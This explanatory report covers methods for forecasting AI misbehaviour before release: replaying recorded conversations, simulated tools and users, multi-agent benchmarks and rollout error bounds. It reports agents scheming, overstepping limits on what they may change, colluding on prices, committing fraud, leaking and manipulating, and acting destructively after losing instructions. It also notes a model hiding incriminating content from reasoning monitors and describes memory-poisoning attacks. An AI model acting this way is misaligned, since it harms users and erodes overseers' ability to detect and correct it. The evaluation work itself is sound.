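The corrections fixed two mistakes the researchers found in the registered comparison. A programming error had made the challenging prompts look worse than they were, and someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Both mistakes favoured the simulation. Since the researchers made the corrections after seeing the results, they do not treat the final *p* = 0.047 as confirmation. The only forecasts registered before the release did not significantly beat either simpler method.

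The paper by Williams and colleagues, which OpenAI released in June 2026, contains these corrections and the negative result, but the shorter accounts omit the negative result. OpenAI's post compares the simulation with the previous model's rates only for kinds of misbehaviour that changed a lot. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the 92 per cent figure but doesn't mention that comparison.

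For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer to the actual rate than the previous model's rate did for 8 of the 11 kinds that changed at least 1.5-fold, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. This is partly a selection effect, since assuming no change is bound to work well for rates that hardly changed and badly for those that changed a lot. Nobody knows before the release which kinds will change a lot. The simulation is useful as a warning of large changes, which matter most to a developer, but for a rate that stays about the same, the last measurement is usually the better estimate.

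### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

Calculator hacking occurred in 11.0 of every 100,000 GPT-5.2 replies. The simulation forecast that the rate would fall to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

A forecast can go wrong because the replay environment differs from the live service, or because people wrote different things to the old model than they write to the new one. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. They then made three comparisons:

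- They compared this replay with GPT-5.4's real rate. The model and the conversations are the same, so any difference comes from the environment.
- They compared GPT-5.4's rate on GPT-5.2's conversations with its rate on its own. The environment is the same, so the difference comes from the prefixes.
- They compared GPT-5.4's rate on GPT-5.2's conversations with its real rate. This is the full error of the forecast.

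The full error is the product of the other two:

forecast / real rate = (rate on old prefixes / rate on new prefixes) × (rate on new prefixes / real rate).

The two errors can therefore cancel. If the environment halves the number of failures and the old prefixes double it, the forecast is exactly right. If engineers then fix only the environment, the forecast becomes twice as high as it should be. So an accurate forecast is weak evidence that the simulation is realistic.

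For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error among the 20 kinds would have been about 2.5-fold. The environment therefore accounts for a factor of at least eight in the error for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the replies and the software behind the live service. They have since fixed this.

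A developer can look for environment errors before release by having the old model replay its own conversations. In the simulation, GPT-5.2 produced 37.6 harassing replies per 100,000, compared with 56.0 in real use, which was an early sign that the simulation undercounted harassment. The simulation then forecast a rate of 36.5 for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 63.4.

Multiplying the old model's real rate by the simulated change removes an error only if the error affects both models equally. For harassment, this would have given about 54, which is much closer to the actual rate. Across the nine kinds with published figures, it improves four of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, makes four worse and leaves extremism unchanged.

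The choice of prefixes also matters. The GPT-5.2 conversations dated from 11 December to 31 January, while the real rates for GPT-5.4 came from 12 to 26 March. Weekly data showed that the typical rate varied more within one model's time in service than from one model to the next. Changes to the instructions that OpenAI gives its models may explain some of this variation. The researchers chose a long window to cover more situations, but now think the most recent conversations might have worked better.

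### Public conversations for outside auditors

Outside auditors can't replay private ChatGPT conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their chats published. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would do better in 63.9 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

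Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, a companion post published on the same day as OpenAI's announcement. They found that 95 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. If the forecast is 10 per 100,000, the real rate could be as low as 1 or as high as 100. That is accurate enough to distinguish common failures from very rare ones, but not to tell whether a failure's rate has doubled.

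The replays reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in real use, even though the conversations were recorded before the behaviour appeared. So a conversation prefix can bring out a new failure without containing an example of it.

Auditors usually can't read a model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning from the grader, the average error for the misalignment categories rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. However, the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where the grader has to judge whether the model knew more than it admitted.

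WildChat is much less informative about agents. The errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely tied to tool use as for the rest. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3 per cent consist only of a greeting.

Auditors can also use public conversations to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in artificial conversations, and the two methods ranked these models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.97. This is surprising because Petri is designed to find serious misbehaviour, such as deception and undermining oversight, while WildChat consists mostly of everyday chat. Sheahan and Carroll do not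 know whether ordinary conversations reveal something about serious risks or Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary failings.

The paper also acknowledges that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. Replacing the judge with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this doesn't rule out the bias.

### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI now reports such replays in some of its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. Before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it replayed GPT-5.4 conversations and estimated that about 56 of every 100,000 replies would potentially break its harassment policy. OpenAI expected the real rates of disallowed content to be lower, because the estimates left out the other safeguards around the model. There is some reason to doubt this, because GPT-5.4's actual harassment rate was higher than the rate forecast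 in simulation.

OpenAI also warned that the estimates could have significant biases. For example, they showed a rise in fabricated facts, but OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from the conversations had produced false flags, perhaps more for one model than for the other. Williams and colleagues scored forecasts only up to GPT-5.4, so their results don't show how accurate these later forecasts were.

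OpenAI tests coding agents by replaying its employees' sessions with the new model. Another model imitates the tools, so the new model can't damage anything real. In these replays, GPT-5.5 seemed slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories, though nearly always in minor ways. It was more likely to treat existing work as its own, to ignore limits on what it could change, or to start acting when the user had only asked a question. In separate coding tests, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely.

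OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a comparison can help a company choose between two models, but it doesn't predict how often the new model will misbehave. A prediction of that kind made it possible to discover the error on calculator hacking.

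### What recorded conversations leave out

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. The company therefore continues to use adversarial tests and human attackers to look for rare and severe failures.

A larger sample can't correct for a grader that no longer detects a failure. Several of the deception categories depend on what the model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. If the reasoning reveals less, the graders may count fewer deceptions even if the model deceives people just as often. Step five would not reveal the undercount, because the same graders count deceptions after release.

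Old conversations also contain only the requests people made to the old model. If the shop lets its new agent change delivery addresses, nobody will have asked the old agent to do this in quite the same way, so the replay will show little about how the new agent handles such requests. World events, seasons and new tools from other companies also change what people ask. Williams and colleagues note that their results come from a series of fairly similar models and shouldn't be taken as evidence that the method works when a model's abilities jump suddenly.

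The method also simulates only the next reply. Suppose the old refund agent rarely sent replacements and the new one sends them readily. Few recorded conversations will contain a customer with two parcels, so in the simulation the new agent will rarely have the chance to make the second refund. After release, it will create those situations itself, and customers may learn that complaining about a late parcel works. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. But those experiments concerned ChatGPT, and an agent that sends parcels and pays out money affects the situations it later faces much more than a chatbot does.

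## Building simulated users, tools and other agents

A recording of the old agent's run is not enough to test a new agent that acts differently. Suppose the new refund agent looks up an order that the old agent never opened. The recording contains no response to that look-up, so the test environment has to generate one. If the agent then refunds $80, the next look-up of that order has to show the refund.

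The evaluator needs simulated tools and a state for them to act on, such as current orders, payments and parcels. A test that goes beyond one reply also needs a simulated customer, and an agent that trades or negotiates needs other agents to deal with.

Giving the agent the real tools would avoid the work of simulating them, but the agent could then do real damage during the test. Williams and colleagues point out that recreating the agent's environment exactly is often impractical too. One coding task can involve hundreds of tool calls, many of which depend on files and services that have changed since the task was recorded.

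### Scripts, containers and invented responses

The easiest simulated tool to build is a script that returns a fixed response to each expected call. It behaves identically in every run, which makes failures easy to reproduce. But a script that returns "delivered, not refunded" will still return that after the agent has paid the refund, and it has no response to a call that its author didn't foresee. According to *AgentCanary* (2026), which presents a framework for testing the security of agents, fixed responses tend to miss tasks that only partly succeed, recovery from errors, and weaknesses that appear only in a particular state.

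AgentCanary runs real programs in a container, a sealed-off computing environment where an agent can edit files and run commands without affecting the machine outside. If the refund agent worked in a container, each refund would change a real database, and later look-ups would show the change. The shop can install its own payment software in the container, but not the systems run by its bank or the courier company. For outside tools like these, AgentCanary uses substitutes that copy the interface, data formats and basic functions of the originals.

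Such environments also tend to be too tidy. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), which describes a system that automatically generates test scenarios, acknowledges that its environments can't fully reproduce ambiguous situations, unreliable tools, or the conflict between finishing a task and respecting a safety limit. It proposes first adding uncertainty and tool failures, then moving selected scenarios to test copies of real applications, and finally testing on limited real work, with a person approving any consequential action.

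Evaluators can check a simulated tool against recordings of the real one, but the results may differ only because the two hold different data. For example, a recording might mention customer 5512 when the simulator's database has no such customer. *MCP-Persona* (2026), which simulates personal applications in code, avoids this by inferring from each recording the state the real tool must have been in. It loads that state into the simulator and then makes the same call.

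The paper's simulated tools scored about three times as high as a baseline simulator on two measures of text similarity. The baseline returned generic error messages instead of the server's own codes and formats, and an agent may react differently to "error" than to "refund period ended on 3 May". A large lead over a baseline with such an obvious defect doesn't establish the paper's stronger claim that nobody could distinguish its tools' behaviour from that of real ones.

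A language model can also read a description of the tool and the agent's call, then write what the tool might have returned. Nobody has to program the tool or foresee the calls. For example, the shop could test its agent with a simulated version of a courier's tracking service.

### ToolEmu

In 2024, Ruan, Dong and colleagues published ToolEmu, which had GPT-4 imitate the tools an agent uses. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) credits ToolEmu with pioneering this approach. It simulated 311 tools from 36 toolkits in 144 test cases, which covered nine kinds of risk. An evaluation took about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours in a real isolated environment. Even the safest agent tested had tool-related failures 23.9 per cent of the time.

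Some of these failures may have come from the simulator. Human reviewers judged 68.8 per cent of the failures that ToolEmu identified to be real-world risks. The remaining 31.2 per cent, which Li and colleagues call a false positive rate, is a share of the flagged failures rather than of the harmless runs. If the same share applied to the safest agent, its failure rate would fall from about 24 to about 16 per cent. That drop is about twice the 3.6-percentage-point standard error that comes from having only 144 cases.

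An imitated tool also enforces no safety rules of its own. Real payment software might reject an excessive refund, but a language model imitating it may report that the refund went through.

Of the 40 agent-safety benchmarks that Li and colleagues surveyed, only ToolEmu uses a model to imitate the tools. Thirty-four use restricted test environments with a defined set of tools, four use containers, and one lets agents act on live systems.

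### Plausible responses with the wrong state

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measures how well language models can simulate real programs. It uses 400 tool calls from 167 environments, such as a system for managing mutual funds. For each call, the researchers gave a model the current state, the call and the tool's source code. The model had to write the tool's response and list every change to the state. The researchers then ran the actual program to get the correct answer.

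All seven models they tested were nearly perfect at leaving the state alone when a call changed nothing. When a call did change something, they got the whole new state right only 10 to 23 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4's results show that the response can be right much more often than the state:

| Changes to the state | Response exactly right | New state exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 100% |
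| 1–2 | 80% | 40% |
| 3–6 | 75% | 17.5% |
| 7–12 | 74% | 26% |

The slight recovery in the last row comes from calls that make the same change many times, which are easier to predict. With exactly five changes, no model got more than 4 per cent right.

Suppose a refund changes the payment total, the order status, the stock count and the log. If the simulator returns "refund issued" but leaves the payment total at zero, the agent can refund the same payment again, and the evaluator will count a double refund that the real software would have blocked. If the simulator instead blocks a second refund that the real software would allow, the evaluator will miss a real failure. The response may not reveal either mistake. Four of the seven models still gave exactly the right response in 50 to 64 per cent of the cases where a call made at least three changes and the model got the new state wrong.

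The test is harsh in that it counts a state as wrong if a single field differs, even a timestamp that nobody could predict without running the program. Liu and colleagues' main results also come from models that answered without reasoning first. But the models also made errors that would spoil any simulation. They often overlooked side effects, and many of them reported no change at all on calls that made five or more changes.

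The test was easier than a real simulation in one respect, because the models received the correct state before every call. A simulator that works from its own earlier answers would carry its mistakes forward. If it has an independent 40 per cent chance of getting each small change right, the chance of a correct state after three such changes is about 6 per cent.

Liu and colleagues also trained a much smaller model for this job. It got 45.3 per cent of all states right, slightly more than the 42.3 per cent for the best of the seven, but its accuracy was also close to zero for five or more changes. The more reliable solution for the shop is to have a program keep the accounts and use a language model only for text, such as the customer's messages or a courier's explanation of a delay.

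### OpenAI's tool simulator

To replay OpenAI employees' coding sessions, Williams and colleagues combined a language model with real programs and recorded data. They used about 120,000 sessions with Codex, the company's coding agent, and replayed only the last turn of each. The recorded sessions came from GPT-5.4, the candidate model was GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.4 also played the tools. The researchers gave this simulator four aids:

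- **The original trajectory.** The simulator could see what the old model had done and what the tools had returned. If the new model made the same call, it could get the same result, and a similar call could get a plausible variation. This also preserved passing faults, such as a service that was briefly down, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.
- **The code from that time.** A container held the project as it stood when the employee asked for help, including files that nobody had yet added to the project's official history. If a command needed no network access, the simulator could run it there and return the real output.
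- **Past tool responses.** The simulator could search a database of calls and responses from other conversations to see what a tool's output normally looks like.
- **Read-only services.** It could look things up in network services, without permission to change anything, to find out what a call would probably have returned.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 the shared beginning of a session and two endings in random order, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the simulated ending, so 50 per cent means it did no better than guessing. The win rate was 11.6 per cent without the aids and 49.5 per cent with all four. Each aid appeared to help on its own, and the gains to add up.

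This is a large improvement, but it shows only that one judge could no longer tell the difference. The simulator and the judge used the same model, so they may have had the same blind spots. The researchers also tuned the instructions for both over eight rounds, alternately making the simulator more convincing and the judge more discerning. A judge not used in this tuning would have given a more independent result. A judge of plausibility can also overlook a wrong state, as the results of Liu and colleagues suggest, although running commands in a container avoids many such errors.

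The original trajectory is also of little use when the evaluator needs it most, which is when GPT-5.5 does something new, such as opening a file that GPT-5.4 ignored. The simulator can copy the real responses only if GPT-5.5 repeats GPT-5.4's steps. Otherwise, it has to depend on the other aids.

OpenAI reports a second check, in which GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions with simulated tools. Its rates of misbehaviour were just about within the margin of error of the real rates. This is better evidence than the win rate, because evaluators want to predict rates of misbehaviour. However, a model replaying its own sessions is likely to repeat many of its earlier calls, so the check is weaker evidence about a model that works differently.

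### How a simulated user gets a goal

To simulate a customer, the evaluator writes an instruction that the agent never sees. It describes what the customer wants, what the customer knows, and which compromises are acceptable. It may also include a persona, such as an impatient man who writes in short sentences. A language model then plays the customer, writing each message in response to the agent.

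A widely used example is τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer service for an airline or an online shop. It has 165 tasks, 50 for the airline and 115 for the shop. The agent has to find out what the customer wants, follow the company's rules and make changes in a database. A program then checks whether the database matches the expected result.

The instruction limits what the test can find. The refund agent pays twice only if a customer with two parcels returns both. A simulated customer who has instructions to "get a replacement for the missing headphones" may thank the agent and leave as soon as it sends one. In that case the double refund can't happen, so the instruction also has to say what the customer does if the first parcel turns up. (Auditors, which deliberately steer a conversation towards failure, have a different purpose.)

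### Comparing simulated users with people

*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) reported consistent differences between people and language models that play users. Two studies from 2026 tested whether such differences change an agent's score.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in the 165 τ-bench tasks, and compared them with 31 simulated users. The agent, GPT-5.2 in every case, succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulated users, and reached 77.8 per cent with the most favourable ones.

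The simulated customers were easier to help. A person might write "Hi, I need help with a return", whereas a simulated customer often gave a full name, e-mail address, order number and date in the first message. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1 per cent of its messages were short, compared with 29 per cent of people's, and 49 per cent were polite, compared with 15 per cent of people's. When it ran into difficulties, it politely tried another approach, while people were more likely to complain.

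Success rates were lower with four models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation than with human users. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rates to poor role-playing rather than greater realism. One of the models sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria do 18 of the shop tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. They recruited about 40 people for most groups, and each person did four tasks. They chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from tasks the agent had never completed in five attempts with a simulated user to tasks it had completed every time.

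To measure how well simulated users predict results with people, they used the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ *wᵢ* | *hᵢ* − *sᵢ* |.

Here *hᵢ* is the agent's success rate with people at difficulty level *i*, *sᵢ* is its success rate with simulated users, and *wᵢ* is the share of the human conversations at that level. The formula uses the absolute value of each gap, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel.

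The agent succeeded 45.2 per cent of the time with the American participants and 50 per cent with simulated users, an average set by how the researchers chose the tasks. The overall gap was only about 5 percentage points, but the errors on particular kinds of task were large, and the ECE was 15.1 points. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated users, it succeeded with people 30.8 per cent of the time, and on those where it had succeeded 60 per cent of the time, its rate with people was 39 per cent.

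Some of the error at the extremes probably comes from chance in selecting the tasks. An agent that completes a task 20 per cent of the time will fail all five attempts about one time in three, so some of the "impossible" tasks would have looked easier in a second test with the same simulated user. Chance in the selection can't explain the differences between groups of people, who all drew their tasks from the same 18. Among the Americans, the success rate was 50.6 per cent for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The ECE was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

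The choice of model for the simulated user also affects the agent's measured success rate. Across all 115 shop tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0 per cent of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9 per cent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who changed the simulated user and the agent at the same time could mistake this difference for an improvement in the agent.

Making a simulated user sound more human doesn't necessarily make it a better predictor. In Zhou and colleagues' study, GPT-4o scored 31.5 out of 100 for similarity to people's communication style, while separate groups of people scored 87.4 when compared with one another. Yet its ECE was 9.6 points, close to the 8.1 points between groups of people. The researchers also tested GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks with a persona based on their findings. Some of its habits became more human, but its ECE rose from 18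 to 29 points. Seshadri and colleagues had more success instructing simulated users to be less polite, which reduced the error for some groups that the simulations had represented badly.

Simulated users can also mislead developers about what to fix. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49 per cent of the failures with simulated users but only 24 per cent of those with people, where the user was more often at fault. A developer who saw only the failures with simulated users might work on the agent's accuracy and overlook its trouble with customers who misunderstand or leave something out.

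The people in both studies were playing a role, with no money or parcel of their own at stake. Some of their mistakes may have come from misreading their instructions, which real customers don't get. The human results are a better benchmark than results from another language model, but they don't directly measure how real customers behave.

Zhou and colleagues also found a problem with the program that scores τ-bench. People judged that the agent had succeeded in 70.6 per cent of the conversations the program had marked as failures, perhaps because the agent had solved the problem in a different but acceptable way or had correctly refused a request. They judged that the agent had failed or only partly succeeded in a third of the conversations the program had marked as successes.

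Zhou and colleagues recommend keeping simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the agents still rank in the same order.

### When several agents meet

Testing one agent at a time can miss behaviour that depends on how others react. Suppose two shops buy the same headphones for $50. Each week, 100 customers are willing to pay up to $80 and buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are equal. If both charge $80, each shop earns 50 × $30 = $1,500 a week. If one shop's pricing agent cuts the price to $78, that shop wins every customer and earns $2,800 that week, $1,300 more than before. But if the other shop's agent responds with further cuts until both charge $60, each shop earns $500 a week from then on, $1,000 less than at $80.

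Two pricing agents that learn that undercutting leads to a price war may keep the price at $80 without being told to collude or exchanging messages. An evaluator who tests one agent against a rival with a fixed price won't see this, because undercutting that rival is always profitable. A week-long test with both agents won't show it either, because the price war comes later.

ColludeBench (2025), one of nine multi-agent benchmarks that Li and colleagues describe, tests for hidden coordination between agents in a pricing market with two sellers, an auction and other tasks. In runs with collusion, consumer surplus (the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they did pay) fell from 79.3 to zero, as it does in the headphone example when both shops charge $80. The benchmark's audit detected every colluding run, with no false alarms in 600 runs. Scoring an audit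 requires knowing which runs involved collusion, so these results show how much collusion can cost buyers and that an audit can detect it, but not how often agents would start colluding on their own.

MultiAgentFraudBench (2025) simulates financial fraud by agents on a social platform, with 2,800 posts covering 28 kinds of fraud. When the agents worked together, 60.2 per cent of their fraud attempts succeeded, roughly double the rate without cooperation. The success rate also rose sharply as the interactions grew longer. Testing the agents separately, or for only a few messages, would have underestimated the danger.

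SafeAgents (2025) more directly compares a single agent with a group in which one agent directs the others. On a set of tests involving risky code, attacks succeeded 62.5 per cent of the time against the single agent and 83.7 per cent of the time against the group. A developer who planned to release the group but tested only its members could therefore have underestimated how often attacks would succeed.

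Agents can leak private information even when no attacker is involved. In MAGPIE (2025), agents had to share some information to complete a joint task while keeping other information private. Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked up to 50.7 per cent of the sensitive information despite explicit instructions not to, and it manipulated others in 38.2 per cent of cases. AgentLeak (2026) found that much of the leakage in such systems happens in the messages between agents, and that an audit of only the final output missed 41.7 per cent of the violations. An evaluator who builds a group of agents therefore needs to record their internal messages as well as what the user sees.

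*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a whole market instead of a single task. Some agents act for consumers and others for businesses as they search for offers, ask questions, negotiate and complete purchases. The paper uses synthetic consumers and businesses to measure how much both sides gain from trade and how vulnerable the agents are to manipulation and bias. A test in which a buying agent reads a fixed list of offers could measure whether the agent picks the best one, but not whether sellers would change their offers to exploit the way it chooses.

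### Failures that need a long run

Some failures can occur with a single agent, but only after a long history. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when an agent's history grows too long, its software usually replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. If the summary omits an instruction such as "ask a member of staff before refunding more than $200", the agent will continue without it. Li and colleagues describe real incidents in which agents took destructive actions after losing instructions this way. None of the 40 benchmarks they surveyed tests for this. A 20-message test can't reveal the problem because it is too short to trigger compaction.

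Long histories can change behaviour even without compaction. Li and colleagues cite Hadeliya and colleagues (2026), who found that refusal rates shifted by 30 to 70 per cent once the text exceeded 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read). Attackers can also exploit long runs. AgentLAB (2026) contains 644 security tests in 28 environments. Some of these tests check whether an attacker can gradually change an agent's objective or plant false information in its memory. Such attacks succeeded against GPT-5.1 about 70 per cent of the time.

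To test the refund agent over a long period, the shop would have to simulate months of business. Stock would run down, customers would come back, and a mistake in March could affect a decision in May. The simulator would have to keep all of this consistent, which is another reason to store the state in an ordinary program. If a language model tracked the state instead and omitted one delivery in March, the simulator's error could look like the agent's incompetence two months later.

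### Are the results artefacts of the setup?

Such simulations may reveal more about their designers' choices than about the agents. The designers decide how many sellers there are, what they can say to each other and whether a new competitor can enter. They may also introduce the bad behaviour themselves. PsySafe (2024), for example, gave one or more agents in a group "dark" personality traits and found dangerous behaviour in 98 to 100 per cent of runs under its strongest attack, even on safe tasks. This shows how bad behaviour can spread through a group, but not how often it would begin on its own. All the agents used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old.

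Small details of a test environment can have large effects on the results. Hopman and colleagues (2026) found that removing a single tool reduced the rate of scheming from 59 to 3 per cent. In BAD-ACTS (2025), where one compromised agent tries to manipulate the others, the success rate ranged from 3 to 53 per cent depending on the model and the setting. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four single-agent benchmarks and found no evidence that the benchmarks ranked them in a similar order (agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1). But the four benchmarks cover different risks, so some of the disagreement may reflect real differences in how the models handle those risks.

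This sensitivity is a good reason not to treat either 59 per cent or 3 per cent as a forecast. A developer who left out the tool would have seen only the lower figure and concluded that the model rarely schemes. The useful finding is that the tool matters, so a developer can check whether the released agent will have it.

Evaluators can look for artefacts by changing one part of the setup at a time. In the headphone market, they could use a different model for the rival, add a third shop, vary what customers are willing to pay, or reword the instruction to "maximise profit". They should also run one agent alone under otherwise identical conditions. If high prices persist through all the changes but disappear when the rival's price is fixed, interaction between the agents is a more likely cause than any single detail of the design.

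Each variation needs many separate runs. Agents in the same market influence each other, so 50 agents trading in one market for a simulated year produce only one independent outcome, even if they make thousands of sales.

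## How far ahead to look

The price war between the two headphone shops appears only in a test that covers several weeks, and the double refund appears only at step six. Longer rollouts can therefore find problems that shorter ones miss, but they can also give worse answers, because the simulated shop may drift further from the real one with each step. If the simulator were perfect, the only reason to limit a rollout's length would be the computing it requires.

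### A bound on the error

Suppose that, whatever has happened so far in a rollout, the simulator's probability distribution over the next step is within *e* of the real one in total variation. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give the same event. If *e* = 0.001, the probability of any event at the next step differs by at most 0.1 percentage points between the simulator and reality.

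Now imagine the same agent starting from the same situation in both. It is always possible to pair up the random draws so that, if the two runs have matched so far, they also match at the next step with probability at least 1 − *e*. They then match for all of the first *H* steps with probability at least (1 − *e*)ᴴ. An event within those steps can happen in one run and not in the other only if the runs have separated. Its probability in the simulator therefore differs from its real probability by at most

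1 − (1 − *e*)ᴴ, which is at most *He*.

Stopping early causes the opposite error. Suppose an agent's first failure comes at step *t* with probability 0.01 × 0.98ᵗ⁻¹. One run in 100 fails at the first step, slightly fewer fail at the second, and half of all runs fail eventually. A test that stops after *H* steps misses a share of

0.01 × (0.98ᴴ + 0.98ᴴ⁺¹ + …) = 0.5 × 0.98ᴴ.

Ignoring sampling error, the estimate of how many runs ever fail can then be wrong by at most 0.5 × 0.98ᴴ + *He*.

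| Horizon *H* | Failures missed | Total bound, *e* = 0.001 | Total bound, *e* = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.334 | 0.354 | 0.336 |
| 50 | 0.182 | 0.232 | 0.187 |
| 114 | 0.050 | 0.164 | 0.061 |
| 228 | 0.005 | 0.233 | 0.028 |
| 500 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.050 |

Looking one more step ahead lowers the bound as long as the chance of a first failure at that step is greater than *e*. In this example, the chance falls below 0.001 after 114 steps and below 0.0001 after 228. A simulator ten times as accurate only doubles the best horizon, but it cuts the bound from about 0.16 to about 0.03.

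This is a worst-case bound. The error reaches *He* only if nearly every mistake pushes the result in the same direction, and most don't. Some mistakes create a failure that would not have happened, others prevent one that would have, and many, such as a wrong courier name in an e-mail, make no difference. If only one mistake in 20 could affect whether a double refund happens, the simulator would add at most about 0.6 percentage points of error at 114 steps, instead of 11.

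A small measured *e* may also be misleading. The bound requires *e* to hold in every situation a rollout can reach, but an evaluator can measure it only in situations it has recordings of. Long rollouts drift into situations unlike the recorded ones, where the simulator may be much less accurate.

The error grows faster when the evaluator is estimating a total, such as the money lost over a whole run, than when estimating the chance of a yes-or-no event. The probability that the two runs have separated by step *t* is at most *te*. If up to $1 is at stake at each step, the expected total can be wrong by up to *e*(1 + 2 + … + *H*), or about *H*²*e*/2 dollars, so doubling the horizon roughly quadruples the bound.

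Longer rollouts also mean that fewer can be run with the same number of simulated steps. With 100,000 steps, a tester can run 2,000 rollouts of 50 steps or 500 rollouts of 200 steps. If the failure rate is the same in both cases, the estimate from the 500 longer rollouts has twice the standard error.

### Planning with an imperfect model

The same trade-off appears in reinforcement learning, where a program learns which actions earn the most reward. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) showed that a planner with an imperfect model can do better by looking less far ahead than the task requires, even when computing time is unlimited.

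They controlled the horizon with a discount factor γ, which makes a reward *t* steps ahead count γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. The horizon is then roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, so γ = 0.99 corresponds to about 100. The task sets one discount factor, γ*, but the planner may use a smaller one. The planner estimates the task's dynamics from *n* observations of each action in each state, and finds the best plan for that estimated model. With probability at least 1 − δ, the plan falls short of the best possible one by at most

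*R*(γ* − γ) / [(1 − γ*)(1 − γ)] + 2*R* / (1 − γ)² × √( ln(2*SAN*/δ) / 2*n* ).

Here *R* is the largest reward, *S* and *A* are the numbers of states and actions, and *N* is the number of plans that could be optimal for some possible dynamics. The first term is the loss from not looking far enough ahead, and it is zero when γ = γ*. The second is the loss from errors in the model, and it grows with γ.

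Part of that growth comes from *N*. At γ = 0, if there are no ties, the only plan that can be best is to always take the largest immediate reward. As γ approaches 1, almost any plan can be best under some dynamics. With many candidates and little data, the planner is likely to pick a plan that looks good only because of chance errors in its model. More data shrinks the second term, so the best horizon gets longer.

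Jiang and colleagues confirmed this on 1,000 random tasks with ten states and two actions each. The loss was high for very short and very long horizons and lowest in between. The best γ rose as the planner got more data but stayed well below the true value of 0.99, even with 50 recorded trajectories.

They found the same pattern with a perfectly accurate simulator. In RockSample, a standard planning problem, they used a form of Monte Carlo tree search with 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulated trajectories per decision. An intermediate search depth always gave the highest reward, and the best depth increased with the number of trajectories. Here the errors came from having too few samples to evaluate the deep branches accurately.

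These results concern choosing a plan, so they apply more directly to searching for the worst case than to estimating a failure rate. A search that picks the most damaging of thousands of continuations will favour those whose damage the simulator overstates. Averaging over random rollouts doesn't select for such errors. An evaluator may therefore trust a simulator for 100 steps when counting failures but for only 20 when searching for them. The evaluator should also check any failure that the search finds against the real software.

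### Starting from recorded situations

A rollout can reach late situations without accumulating many errors if it starts late. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) calls this a branched rollout. The program starts from a situation that really occurred and simulates only the next *k* steps.

At first, their bound was best at *k* = 0, which meant not using the simulator at all, because it assumed a worst-case simulator error when the program's behaviour changed. They then measured this error and found that it was smaller for simulators trained on more data. With the measured error in the formula, a *k* above zero could be best if the error was low enough.

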